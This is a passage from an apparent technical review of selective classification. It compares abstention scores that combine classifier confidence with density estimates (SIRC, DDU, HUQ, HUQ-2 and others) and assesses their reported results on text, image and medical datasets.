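where $r(x)$ is the expected loss on $x$ if it is in-domain, or $1-m(x)$ for right-or-wrong answers. On a plot of $r(x)$ against the density ratio, the boundary between answering and abstaining is a straight line. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) finds the same kind of linear combination for three objectives: one based on costs, one that bounds the shares of each group that the system answers, and one that bounds precision and recall.

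The formulation in *SCOD* doesn't include the share of out-of-scope inputs. This is an advantage because operators rarely know that share, and it can change over time.

The factor $t$ appears because selective risk divides the errors by the share of inputs answered. With $\alpha=0.5$, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9 if the system must answer 90% of in-domain inputs and 0.5 if it must answer half of them. A hybrid score with one fixed weight therefore can't be optimal at every point of a risk-coverage curve under this objective, even if both of its components are exact.

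### SIRC

Before these results, Xia and Bouganis (2022) proposed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They designed it by intuition, having noticed in their work with image classifiers that better detection of out-of-distribution images could make abstention worse.

One example is the energy score, which is computed from the logits. On a classifier for 200 kinds of image, with nature photographs as the out-of-scope inputs, the energy score separated in-domain from out-of-scope images better than softmax response did. The improvement came from misclassified in-domain images, whose scores moved closer to those of correctly classified ones. The energy score was no better at separating nature photographs from correctly classified images, and it was worse at finding the classifier's errors.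 Mixing up misclassified and out-of-scope images does not harm abstention, because the system should reject both.

SIRC therefore starts from a confidence score $S_1$ with maximum $S_1^{\max}$ and adjusts it with a second score $S_2$, which is lower for out-of-scope inputs. With the sign changed so that higher values mean more doubt, the formula is

$$u_{\text{SIRC}}(x)=\big(S_1^{\max}-S_1(x)\big)\Big(1+e^{-b\,(S_2(x)-a)}\Big).$$

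If $S_1$ is softmax response, the first factor is $1-m(x)$. For $S_2$, Xia and Bouganis use either the sum of the absolute values of the embedding's components or the negative length of the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of the training data. They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the in-domain mean of $S_2$ and $b$ to one over the standard deviation, so neither setting requires out-of-scope examples.

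For an input with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so the score is nearly the same as softmax response. The factor rises to 2 when $S_2$ is three standard deviations below the mean and to 21 when it is six below. If the system abstains when $u_{\text{SIRC}}$ exceeds 0.3, it answers an average input only if the top probability is at least about 0.71. That minimum rises to 0.85 at three standard deviations below the mean and to 0.986 at six.

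The second factor is never below 1, so it can only add doubt. The first factor alone is enough to reject any input with a top probability under 0.7, so $S_2$ affects decisions only among the more confident inputs. This protects the ranking of in-domain errors. Xia and Bouganis show that, with their scores, a plain sum $S_1+cS_2$ improves the detection of out-of-scope images only by losing much of that ranking. A plain product $S_1S_2$ has another problem, because adding a constant to $S_2$ changes how it ranks inputs.

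Their objection to sums seems to contradict the proofs that a sum is optimal, but the proofs concern the true density ratio, and $S_2$ is a different quantity. The two rules look more alike once the SIRC formula is multiplied out:

$$u_{\text{SIRC}}(x)=(1-m(x))+(1-m(x))\,e^{-b\,(S_2(x)-a)}.$$

If the exponential were proportional to the density ratio, the score would differ from the optimal rule only in the factor $1-m(x)$ in the second term. This factor makes density count for less as confidence rises. A top probability of exactly 1 gives a score of zero, however unusual the input. At a top probability of 0.99995, which a linear last layer can easily produce far from the training data, $S_2$ would have to be almost 12 standard deviations below its mean before the system abstained. The optimal rule, by contrast, abstains at any confidence if the density ratio is high enough.

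In image experiments, SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax response across a wide range of out-of-distribution datasets. Franc and colleagues also found that it performed very well, although their own method, which estimates the optimal rule, did better in their image tests.

### Where the density ratio comes from

The optimal rule needs $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$, but a training set contains no information about $P_{\text{out}}$, because the same training set is compatible with any distribution of out-of-scope inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that no learning method that uses only in-domain data, however much it has, can be guaranteed to come close to the optimal rule for every possible pair of distributions. A method therefore has to assume something about out-of-scope inputs or collect examples of them.

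A density score contains such an assumption, usually unstated. For a single Gaussian, the plain Mahalanobis distance determines the density ratio only if out-of-scope inputs are spread evenly over the embedding space. Relative Mahalanobis distance assumes instead that they resemble the background corpus. If that is true and both Gaussians fit, the distance is twice the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant, so an increase of 10 in the distance multiplies the ratio by about 148. Anyone who simply adds the distance to $1-m(x)$ therefore gets a different ranking from the optimal one, even under ideal conditions. (HUQ, the hybrid score of Vazhentsev and colleagues, avoids the question of units by using ranks, but ranks aren't density ratios either.)

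The alternative is to collect unlabelled inputs from deployment. If a share $\pi$ of them is in-domain, their distribution is $P_{\text{mix}}=\pi P_{\text{in}}+(1-\pi)P_{\text{out}}$, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}=\frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}-\pi\right).$$

A second classifier, trained to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs, can estimate the ratio on the right. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate $\pi$ from inputs that are certain to be in-domain, because the ratio equals $\pi$ for those inputs. This would be fairly practical for a moderation platform, since new comments arrive all the time and need no labels.

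Small errors in the second classifier have a large effect on the estimate when out-of-scope inputs are rare. Suppose 90% of deployment comments are in-domain, and a comment is 1.2 times as common in deployment as in the training data. Its density ratio is (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 3. If the second classifier estimates 1.1 instead of 1.2, the computed density ratio is 2, so an 8% error in the classifier's estimate causes a 33% error in the density ratio.

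The image experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues show how much the rule's performance depends on the density estimate. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve on which an answered out-of-scope image counts three times as much as a misclassified in-domain one, so the values aren't comparable with ordinary AURC. One version of their rule replaces the density ratio with the reciprocal of an existing detection score. They tested it on a classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, with house numbers as the out-of-scope images. Using the size of the embedding as the detection score, the rule had an area of 0.223, compared with 0.295 for SIRC and 0.318 for softmax response, where lower is better.

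On a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, the same version of the rule was worse than softmax response on all eight out-of-scope datasets. On photographs of places, for example, it scored 0.261, worse than the 0.227 for softmax response. This version used the embedding size as a stand-in for the density ratio. When they instead used the part of the embedding outside the main directions of the training data, the same formula beat softmax response on five of the eight datasets. They acknowledge that with inaccurate estimates their rule often does worse than SIRC with the same estimates.

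Learning the ratio from deployment images had a similar limitation. The learned ratio gave the best result on five of seven datasets when the out-of-scope images in the unlabelled sample came from the same source as those in the test. When they came from a different source, the versions that used no deployment data often did better. None of these experiments involved text, so they support the theory's warning about poor estimates more than they support any particular score for language models.

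### Shifted inputs and the probability of error

The cost-based rule also assumes that no answer to an input from $P_{\text{out}}$ can be right, so it abstains needlessly on shifted inputs that the model answers correctly. A more general rule is to abstain when the probability that the model's answer is wrong, $P(\text{error}\mid x)$, exceeds a threshold. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones.

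Suppose $x$ is in-domain with probability $q(x)$ and otherwise comes from another source. If the model's answer to $x$ is right with probability $a_{\text{in}}(x)$ in the first case and $a_{\text{other}}(x)$ in the second, then

$$P(\text{error}\mid x)=1-q(x)\,a_{\text{in}}(x)-(1-q(x))\,a_{\text{other}}(x).$$

Suppose a model gives its top answer for a text a probability of 0.9, and such answers are right 90% of the time on in-domain inputs. Suppose also that the text has a 50% chance of coming from the other source. If the other source is out-of-scope, $a_{\text{other}}$ is zero and the probability of error is 0.55. If the model is right 70% of the time on such texts from the other source, the probability of error is 0.2. If it is right 90% of the time on them, as it is in-domain, the probability of error is 0.1, which matches the confidence score. The cost-based rule treats all three cases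 alike. If the two sources are equally common, the density ratio is 1, and with the costs used earlier the system abstains every time.

The case with equal accuracy matters in practice because many shifts change which texts the model receives but not the correct label for a given text. Under such a shift, class probabilities that were exact remain exact, $P(\text{error}\mid x)$ is still $1-m(x)$, and Chow's rule is still optimal. Density can then help only if the model's probabilities are wrong in a way that varies with distance from the training data.

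A calibrated classifier can still be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones at the same confidence. Suppose 1,000 comments have a confidence of 0.9, and the classifier gets 25 of the 500 most familiar ones wrong and 75 of the other 500. It classifies 90% of the comments correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated at 0.9. A density score can separate the two halves, which softmax response can't do, and abstaining on the less familiar half removes three quarters of the errors. If each half had 50 errors, the same abstentions would remove only half the errors, no more than abstaining at random. The benefit therefore depends on how accuracy changes with distance at a given confidence, which researchers can measure only on labelled examples.

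*Know When to Abstain* reaches the same target through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test between two hypotheses. Its optimal score is $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the density of inputs the model gets right and $p_w$ is the density of inputs it gets wrong. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the odds of a correct answer, so it ranks inputs exactly as $P(\text{error}\mid x)$ does. If a model is right 90% of the time, its odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1. An input three times as dense among correct answers as among wrong ones has odds of 27 to 1, or an error probability of 3.6%. Unlike the ratio in the cost-based rule, this one allows an unfamiliar input to be safe. The paper also proves that softmax response is optimal if it equals the probability of being right for every input, a much stronger condition than ordinary calibration.

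To estimate the ratio, the paper splits the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. One score, Δ-MDS, compares the Mahalanobis distances to the two groups and is optimal if the embeddings in each group are Gaussian. Another, Δ-KNN, compares the logarithms of the nearest-neighbour distances and becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. According to the paper, its methods consistently beat existing ones on image and language tasks with shifted inputs.

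Both scores need enough errors to learn from. Granese and colleagues point out that a well-trained classifier may make too few to train a good error detector. Δ-KNN also becomes less informative very far from the training data, where a density score should help most. The distances to the two groups are almost the same there, so their logarithms nearly cancel and the score approaches zero, whatever the true error rate.

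*Know When to Abstain* proposes adding a distance score to a score based on the logits. It supports this with a lemma about adding two scores that are each optimal under their own estimates of the densities $p_c$ and $p_w$. But two scores that were optimal for the true densities would rank all inputs identically, so adding them would not change the ranking. The case for combining the distance and logit scores therefore depends on both being imperfect in different ways.

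Granese and colleagues estimate $P(\text{error}\mid x)$ from the softmax probabilities alone, so they don't need labelled errors. One of their scores is equivalent to softmax response, and the other uses $1-\sum_c p(c\mid x)^2$, the chance that two labels drawn independently from the model's probabilities differ. They use the second score to bound the true error probability from above and below, but the bounds widen as the model's class probabilities move away from the true ones at $x$. The bounds may be too wide to be useful far from the training data, where the model's probabilities are least reliable.

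## Combining ranks in text classifiers

Adding a Mahalanobis distance to a softmax-response score gives almost the same ranking as the distance alone, because the distances are much larger. ELECTRA, one of the language models in the 2023 study of HUQ, represents each text as an embedding of 768 numbers. If the embeddings of each class are Gaussian, the squared distance of a training text from its own class mean averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The softmax-response score of a two-class classifier lies between 0 and 0.5, so adding it raises a text's total by at most about 0.013 standard deviations.

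Dividing each score by its standard deviation would help, but a few extremely distant texts can inflate the standard deviation and compress the other texts' scores into a narrow range. Rank fusion avoids this by replacing each score with its rank among the scores of a reference set and then combining the ranks. Squaring the distances does not change their ranks, and an extreme text takes up only one rank, however distant it is.

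Ranking keeps the order of the inputs but discards the gaps between their scores. If a classifier is nearly always right, half of the reference comments may have top probabilities above 0.999. Comments at 0.9999 and 0.999 could be forty places apart in a ranking of a hundred, although their expected error rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Comments at 0.9 and 0.6 might be only three places apart. Losing the gaps doesn't affect abstention based on a single score, which depends only on the order, but it does affect a sum of two ranks, because the gaps determine how much of one kind of doubt outweighs the other.

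### Density as a gate

A system can also avoid the problem of the two scores being on different scales by using them one after the other. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) do this for images in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They train a classifier with spectral normalisation, then pass the training set through it once to fit a Gaussian mixture. For a new image, the system first checks the density under this mixture. If the density is low, the system treats the image as out-of-distribution and ignores the softmax probabilities. If it is high, the system uses softmax entropy to decide whether the image is clear or ambiguous.

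The density threshold comes from the training set, so it requires no out-of-distribution examples. It is presumably the density that 99% of training images exceed. (The paper counts everything below the "99% quantile" as out-of-distribution, which, read literally, would reject nearly all the training images.)

To show that both checks are necessary, Mukhoti and colleagues made a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Half of its images are ordinary handwritten digits, and the other half blend two digits, so that more than one label is plausible. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Density separated clothing from digits, but clear and blended digits had overlapping densities. Entropy separated clear digits from blended ones, but it could take any value on clothing, and the same picture could have low entropy under one classifier and high entropy under another trained on the same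 data.

They also prove that this inconsistency is to be expected. The proof uses the fact that an ensemble's entropy equals the average entropy of its members plus the mutual information, which measures their disagreement. Suppose an unfamiliar picture and a blended digit both have a total entropy of 1.0, but the mutual information is 0.6 for the picture and 0.1 for the digit. The average entropy of the members is then 0.4 for the picture and 0.9 for the digit, so at least one member must be less uncertain about the picture than about the digit. Anyone who trains a single classifier may get that one.

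DDU uses a Gaussian mixture to estimate density and a separate softmax layer to predict class probabilities. The mixture could also provide class probabilities through Bayes' rule, but the mixture that fits the density best may not give the best-calibrated probabilities.

The gate works only if the network represents unfamiliar inputs differently from its training data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by giving ImageNet classifiers images from outside the training classes. With ResNet-50, a network whose design helps preserve differences between inputs, density detected these images with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for softmax entropy. With VGG-16, an older network without that design, density reached only 0.52, hardly better than chance. These experiments measured detection of unfamiliar images, not whether the gate improves selective prediction.

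The gate's drawback for selective prediction is that it sorts inputs into three categories instead of ranking them. The obvious ranking treats every low-density input as more uncertain than every other input. A tiny difference in density at the threshold then outweighs any difference in confidence, and the system abstains on shifted inputs that it would have answered correctly. Vazhentsev and colleagues object to DDU on similar grounds. A classifier can generalise beyond the dense regions of its training data, so its confidence is still somewhat informative outside them.

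### HUQ branch by branch

HUQ treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently, as DDU does, but gives each input a rank-based score. Let $u_{\mathrm{dens}}$ be a density score and $u_{\mathrm{conf}}$ a confidence-based uncertainty score such as one minus the top probability. Let $\mathrm{rank}(u,S)$ be the number of examples in a reference set $S$ with a score below $u$. HUQ calls an input in-distribution if its density score is at most $\delta_{\min}$, and $S_{\mathrm{near}}$ contains the reference examples that meet this condition. The hybrid score is

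$$u_{\mathrm{HUQ}}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{rank}(u_{\mathrm{conf}},S_{\mathrm{near}}) & \text{if } u_{\mathrm{dens}}\le\delta_{\min},\ u_{\mathrm{conf}}\le\delta_{\max}\\[2pt] \mathrm{rank}(u_{\mathrm{conf}},S) & \text{if } u_{\mathrm{dens}}\le\delta_{\min},\ u_{\mathrm{conf}}>\delta_{\max}\\[2pt] (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{rank}(u_{\mathrm{dens}},S)+\alpha\,\mathrm{rank}(u_{\mathrm{conf}},S) & \text{if } u_{\mathrm{dens}}>\delta_{\min}.\end{cases}$$

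If an input is familiar and the classifier is fairly confident, HUQ ranks it by confidence among the familiar examples only. There are few of these, so its rank is low, which reflects the assumption that such predictions are the most trustworthy. If an input is familiar but the classifier's uncertainty exceeds $\delta_{\max}$, HUQ ranks it by confidence among all reference examples, which gives it a high rank. All other inputs get a weighted mean of their confidence and distance ranks, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the confidence rank.

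Both thresholds are percentiles of the training set's scores. The search range for $\delta_{\min}$ runs from 0 to the 20th percentile, and the options for $\delta_{\max}$ are the 90th, 95th and 100th. (The paper prints these values as tiny percentages, but its charts show that they are fractions.) HUQ's definition of in-distribution is therefore much narrower than in-domain. At most the closest fifth of the training set qualifies, and the rest would get the weighted mean. In charts for single ELECTRA classifiers, the search chose a $\delta_{\min}$ of 0 on three of the eight datasets, so HUQ uses almost only the weighted mean there.

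The table below shows how the branches interact for ten reference comments. The second row gives their distances from the training data, and the third gives one minus the top probability.

| Reference comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 120 |
| SR score | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

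Set $\delta_{\min}=20$, $\delta_{\max}=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Comments 1 to 4 are then in-distribution, a larger share than HUQ's own settings would allow. Three new comments, one for each branch, get these scores:

| New comment | Distance | SR score | Distance rank | SR rank | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and fairly clear | 14 | 0.12 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 14 | 0.26 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
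| Unfamiliar | 60 | 0.12 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The clear comment scores 3 because three of the four in-distribution examples have lower SR scores. The ambiguous comment scores 8 because eight of all ten examples have lower SR scores. The unfamiliar comment scores 7, the mean of 8 and 6.

The HUQ score jumps at the thresholds. If the clear comment's top probability fell from 0.75 to 0.74, its SR score would rise from 0.25 to 0.26 and its HUQ score from 3 to 8. With 1,000 reference examples and $\delta_{\min}$ at the 20th percentile, the HUQ score could jump from below 200 to about 900. At the other threshold, the score can move in the wrong direction. If the ambiguous comment's distance rose from 20 to 21, its score would become the weighted mean of its distance rank, 4, and its SR rank, 8. Its HUQ score would drop from 8 to 6, although the comment would be less familiar and the classifier no more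 confident.

The formula also depends on counting examples instead of computing their share of each reference set. With shares, the three scores would be 0.75, 0.8 and 0.7, and the familiar, fairly clear comment would look riskier than the unfamiliar one.

Another weakness of a weighted mean, which a gate doesn't share, is that high confidence can cancel out a large distance. Suppose a newsgroup classifier receives a soup recipe that is farther from the training data than all 1,000 reference examples, but its top probability for the recipe is higher than for any of them. With $\alpha=0.5$, the recipe's HUQ score is 500, the same as for a post that ranks in the middle on both measures. A system that abstains on a tenth of its inputs would almost certainly classify the recipe, whereas DDU's gate would reject it.

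### Choosing the weight and thresholds

The grid search for $\alpha$ and the thresholds selects the combination with the lowest AURC on the 20% of the training set used for validation. But Vazhentsev and colleagues train the final classifiers on the full training set, including this 20%. If they also used those classifiers in the search, the chosen weight might not suit new texts.

Of the three settings, $\alpha$ has the largest effect. In one set of charts, each for a single ELECTRA classifier, the chosen weight on confidence ranges from 0.3 on Jigsaw, a set of toxic comments, to 0.9 on the Amazon reviews. Except on ImplicitHate, a hate-speech dataset, some weight between 0 and 1 gives a lower AURC than either extreme. The chosen weight isn't always stable, since on ImplicitHate it is 0.7 in one chart and 1.0 in another, apparently for different trained classifiers.

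Even a good weight can't help if both scores are misleading. The classifier correctly predicted neutral for the ToxiGen sentence "in the end, it is the american taxpayer who pays for all of this". The sentence ranked at the 53rd percentile of uncertainty by softmax response, the 91st by Mahalanobis distance and the 66th by HUQ. A system that abstained on the most uncertain 40% of its inputs by HUQ would therefore have discarded a correct answer.

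### Results on eight datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ with two language models, ELECTRA and BERT, each with 110 million parameters. Five of their eight datasets cover toxicity or hate speech. The other three are 20 Newsgroups, which contains newsgroup posts on twenty topics, SST-5, which contains sentences with five sentiment labels, and Amazon, which contains product reviews with five sentiment labels. The Twitter dataset had no standard test set, so they made one from tweets on which annotators disagreed strongly, which makes it unusually ambiguous. For each model and dataset, they trained five classifiers with different random seeds.

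The ELECTRA results below are summed AURC values, where lower is better, with the spread across the five classifiers. HUQ-MD is HUQ with Mahalanobis distance as its density score.

| Dataset | SR | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 ± 5.0 | 11.8 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 2.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 ± 6.1 | 66.2 ± 7.0 | 63.7 ± 5.5 |
| Jigsaw | 112 ± 17 | 101 ± 19 | 95 ± 11 |
| Twitter | 887 ± 17 | 913 ± 28 | 878 ± 16 |
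| ImplicitHate | 380 ± 20 | 386 ± 53 | 386 ± 31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 ± 33 | 436 ± 32 | 383 ± 34 |
| SST-5 | 446 ± 5 | 459 ± 12 | 434 ± 5 |
| Amazon | 3,529 ± 62 | 4,693 ± 249 | 3,551 ± 57 |

The largest gain is on 20 Newsgroups, where the average selective risk (AURC divided by about 7,500 test posts) falls from 5.8% with softmax response to 5.1% with HUQ-MD. This is a reduction of 11.6% relative to softmax response. The paper reports a 13% improvement because it divides the difference by HUQ's AURC instead.

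The paper describes the improvements on six of the eight datasets as significant, for both ELECTRA and BERT. With ELECTRA, the gain over the better base score exceeds the spread only on 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. On ToxiGen, the gain is 2.5, with spreads of 5.5 and 7.0. For BERT, the six include Twitter, where the AURC is 896.7 for softmax response and 896.3 for HUQ-MD. The averages and spreads alone can't show whether such small differences are real.

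The 20 Newsgroups result is the most convincing because it also holds for other combinations. With robust density estimation (RDE) instead of Mahalanobis distance, HUQ reduces the AURC from 432 to 366 with ELECTRA and from 331 to 290 with BERT. These reductions are much larger than the scores' spreads of 10 to 20. On SST-5, the gain disappears with BERT: HUQ-MD has an AURC of 465, compared with 461 for Mahalanobis distance alone.

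On 20 Newsgroups, softmax response and Mahalanobis distance perform about equally well, so combining them could help most there if they miss different errors. They are also about equal on ImplicitHate, but combining them doesn't help, so similar performance isn't enough to make a combination useful. When one score is much better than the other, HUQ mostly performs close to the better one. On the Amazon reviews, HUQ-MD is slightly worse than softmax response but has a much lower AURC than Mahalanobis distance. On ParaDetox, it avoids the high AURC of softmax response.

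This protection has limited value, because the labelled validation texts that HUQ needs could also be used to identify the better base score. On most of these datasets, HUQ improves only slightly on the better base score. It adds less than 5% to the classifier's running time, whereas a five-model ensemble takes five times as long as a single classifier. The HUQ paper attributes the cases without a gain to large differences between training and test texts.

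HUQ has the least room to improve on RDE. With ELECTRA on ParaDetox, RDE alone gets 9.0 and HUQ-RDE gets 8.9. With BERT, both get 8.55 with the same spread, which suggests that the search chose settings equivalent to RDE alone. On ToxiGen, RDE alone does slightly better than HUQ-RDE, at 63.2 compared with 63.4. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute RDE's results to its separate covariance for each class, which would leave less for confidence to add.

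Having a separate covariance for each class can't fully explain RDE's performance, because DDU's density estimate has one too, and its AURC on Jigsaw is 171, compared with 93 for RDE and 112 for softmax response. RDE also reduces the number of dimensions and limits the influence of outliers, and these steps may matter more. On Twitter, RDE does worse than softmax response, with an AURC of 1,066 compared with 887. HUQ-RDE reduces this to 905, which is still worse than softmax response.

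The rows labelled DDU in the paper use only the density, without Mukhoti and colleagues' gate, so the results don't show whether HUQ's weighted mean is better than a gate. With this density, HUQ improves on both base scores on all eight datasets with ELECTRA and on five with BERT, though again often by less than the spread. Replacing softmax response with entropy makes almost no difference to HUQ.

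Vazhentsev and colleagues also adapted to text SelectiveNet, an image-classification method that trains a classifier and its abstention rule together for a fixed coverage. On the three text datasets they tested, softmax response from an ordinary classifier was better at every coverage. On 20 Newsgroups at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet made 794 errors on average, compared with 486 for softmax response.

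### HUQ-2

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues replaced HUQ's branches with a single formula in their 2025 study of medical texts. They describe two faults in the original. An ambiguous but familiar input can get a higher score than an unfamiliar one near the decision boundary, as in the example with ten comments. Ranks within different subsets of the reference set are also hard to compare. For a reference set $S$ of $N$ examples, write $E$ for an input's density rank and $A$ for its rank by confidence-based uncertainty. The new score is

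$$u_{\mathrm{HUQ\text{-}2}}=(1-\alpha)\,E^2\Big(1-\frac{A}{cN}\Big)+\alpha\,A^2\Big(1-\frac{E}{cN}\Big),$$

where the validation search picks $c$ from 1, 2 and 3, as well as $\alpha$. Squaring gives more weight to high ranks, so one strong reason for doubt counts for more than two moderate ones. The factors in brackets reduce the weight of each score as the rank of the other rises, and a larger $c$ weakens this effect.

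With $\alpha=0.5$ and $c=2$, the familiar and fairly clear comment from the example scores 17.6, the ambiguous one 30.0 and the unfamiliar one 33.2. HUQ-2 thus reverses the order from HUQ, which put the ambiguous comment above the unfamiliar one. The score also no longer changes when the ambiguous comment's distance rises from 20 to 21, because there is no threshold between those distances.

Squaring also gives the soup recipe a higher score than a post with middling ranks, whereas HUQ scored the two equally. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the recipe has a distance rank of 1 and an uncertainty rank of 0, so its HUQ-2 score is 0.5, the highest possible with these settings. A post with both ranks at 0.5 scores 0.19.

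The factors in brackets cause a new problem, however. With $c=1$, an input that is more unfamiliar and more uncertain than every reference example gets the lowest possible score, zero, because both factors are zero. With ten reference examples, an input ranked 9 on both scores gets 8.1, compared with 15.2 for the familiar and fairly clear comment with the same settings. This is a worse version of the fault that HUQ-2 is meant to repair. The effect is weaker with $c=2$ or 3 but remains. For the recipe with $c=2$, raising the uncertainty rank from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.44. The validation search can avoid bad settings only if the validation texts include enough errors of this kind.

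### Hybrid scores on medical texts

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues compared HUQ and HUQ-2 with their base scores on eight medical datasets. Five are small datasets for detecting depression or anxiety. The three large ones are for predicting patients' deaths from hospital notes in the MIMIC-III database, assigning one of 363 diagnoses to outpatient visits in a European city, and assigning the fifty most frequent diagnosis codes to hospital records in MIMIC-IV. They trained five classifiers on each dataset except the outpatient one, on which they trained only one because it has nine million records.

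The table covers the large tasks and two of the anxiety datasets. Scores are for the first half of the rejections, where 0 means random abstention, 1 means perfect abstention, and negative scores are worse than random. The MIMIC-IV row uses F1 instead of the error rate because a hospital record has about five codes on average, so a prediction is seldom entirely right or wrong.

| Task | SR | MD | RDE | HUQ-MD | HUQ-2-MD | HUQ-RDE | HUQ-2-RDE |
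|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (MIMIC-III) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Outpatient diagnoses | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Codes (MIMIC-IV) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Anxiety, picture descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.01 |

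The MIMIC-IV codes provide the best evidence for combining scores. HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance gets 0.34, compared with 0.25 for softmax response and 0.26 for the distance alone, with a spread of 0.01 for each. The two base scores are about equally good, as on 20 Newsgroups, and the gain from combining them suggests that they miss different errors.

In predicting deaths, HUQ-2-MD beats both its components by about 0.1. However, RDE, the best density score, gets 0.45 alone, so HUQ-2-MD improves on it by only 0.02, about the size of the spread. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off, does better than either, at 0.49. For the outpatient visits, RDE alone gets only 0.17, but adding it to softmax response raises the result from 0.40 to 0.47. A weak score can therefore still add information, although this result comes from a single classifier,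 so we don't know how much the difference would vary between training runs. According to the paper, abstaining on the 40% of visits with the highest HUQ-RDE scores raised accuracy by 15%, from a base of 72%.

HUQ-2 isn't consistently better than HUQ. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues combined each method with three density scores, including DDU's, and tested the combinations on the three large tasks. HUQ-2 did better in four of the nine comparisons and worse in three, with two ties. For outpatient visits, the older HUQ-RDE was the best of all the scores they tested.

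On the two anxiety datasets in the table, plain Mahalanobis distance beats every hybrid. One dataset contains informal letters by 202 people and the other contains picture descriptions by 190 people, both from the same Russian corpus. The classifiers were about 57% accurate on a two-class task, so they had learned little, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the picture descriptions, softmax response gets −0.29, which means that confident answers were wrong more often than average.

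With $\alpha$ and $\delta_{\min}$ set to zero, HUQ-MD could have come close to the distance score's 0.11 on the picture descriptions, but it got −0.17. The search evidently led to settings that suited a few validation texts but not the test texts. It isn't clear that the distance works either, because the spreads are 0.17 for the distance and 0.23 for HUQ-MD. On the third anxiety dataset, 413 comments about the COVID-19 pandemic, the best hybrid gets 0.18, DDU's density 0.17 and softmax response 0.16. These differences are too small to matter in practice.

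Results were better on depression essays by 557 people, partly because the classifier was correct about 81% of the time. HUQ-RDE scores 0.57 ± 0.07, compared with 0.55 ± 0.08 for RDE and 0.53 ± 0.13 for softmax response. Over the whole curve, HUQ-2-RDE scores 0.74, compared with 0.68 for RDE and 0.62 for softmax response, but the spreads of 0.11 to 0.26 are again larger than the gains.

The hybrids offered no advantage when the system abstained on individual diagnosis codes instead of whole MIMIC-IV records. With the settings selected on validation data, the curves of HUQ and HUQ-2 coincided with the confidence score's curve. One likely reason is that each record has only one embedding, so its distance from the training data is the same for all fifty codes. That distance may indicate that the record is difficult, but it can't help identify which code is wrong.

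### Errors in dense regions

Some errors should be especially hard to detect with density scores. In BERT embeddings of short texts labelled with emotions, Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GCUL*, found that misclassified texts form a compact cluster instead of lying at the edges of the data. They suggest that texts with similar ambiguities, such as overlapping emotions, end up close together. If so, a new text of this kind lies near many training texts, so its density rank makes it look safe, and HUQ can detect the error only through low confidence.

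Part of the evidence for the cluster is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings that can exaggerate how separate groups are. The abstention method gives a more practical test. Fan and colleagues first train a classifier on eleven emotions and collect the texts it gets wrong. They then divide the embeddings into twelve clusters, starting from the median of each emotion and the median of the misclassified texts. They relabel the cluster with the most mixed labels as "uncertain" and train a new classifier with twelve classes. The system abstains whenever this classifier predicts "uncertain".

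This method, like the Δ-MDS score in *Know When to Abstain*, uses the position of known errors as well as the distance from the training data as a whole. A system could therefore treat one dense region as safe and another as risky, which a plain density score can't do.

On a dataset of 106,355 short texts, the method abstained on 8.49% of the test texts and classified 94.98% of the rest correctly. The paper compares this with 89.37% for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on all texts. Abstaining based on any useful confidence score would also raise accuracy on the remaining texts, so much of the difference may not come from the clusters. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper names both DistilBERT and an older kind of network, with an accuracy of 87.83%, as the base classifier.

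Fan and colleagues propose a check for whether such a cluster is worth rejecting. Suppose 10% of predictions are wrong, and the cluster contains 60% of the errors and 3% of the correct predictions. If the system rejects the cluster, it abstains on 8.7% of texts, and its error rate on the rest is 4.4%. By their criterion, rejecting the cluster is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 0.65 times as bad as an error. (Counting errors per text received instead of per text answered gives 0.69.) In 410 simulations, no useless cluster passed the check, but a useful one failed it 25 times. However, the simulated data was designed to contain a cluster of confusing examples, and real errors may form several clusters or none.

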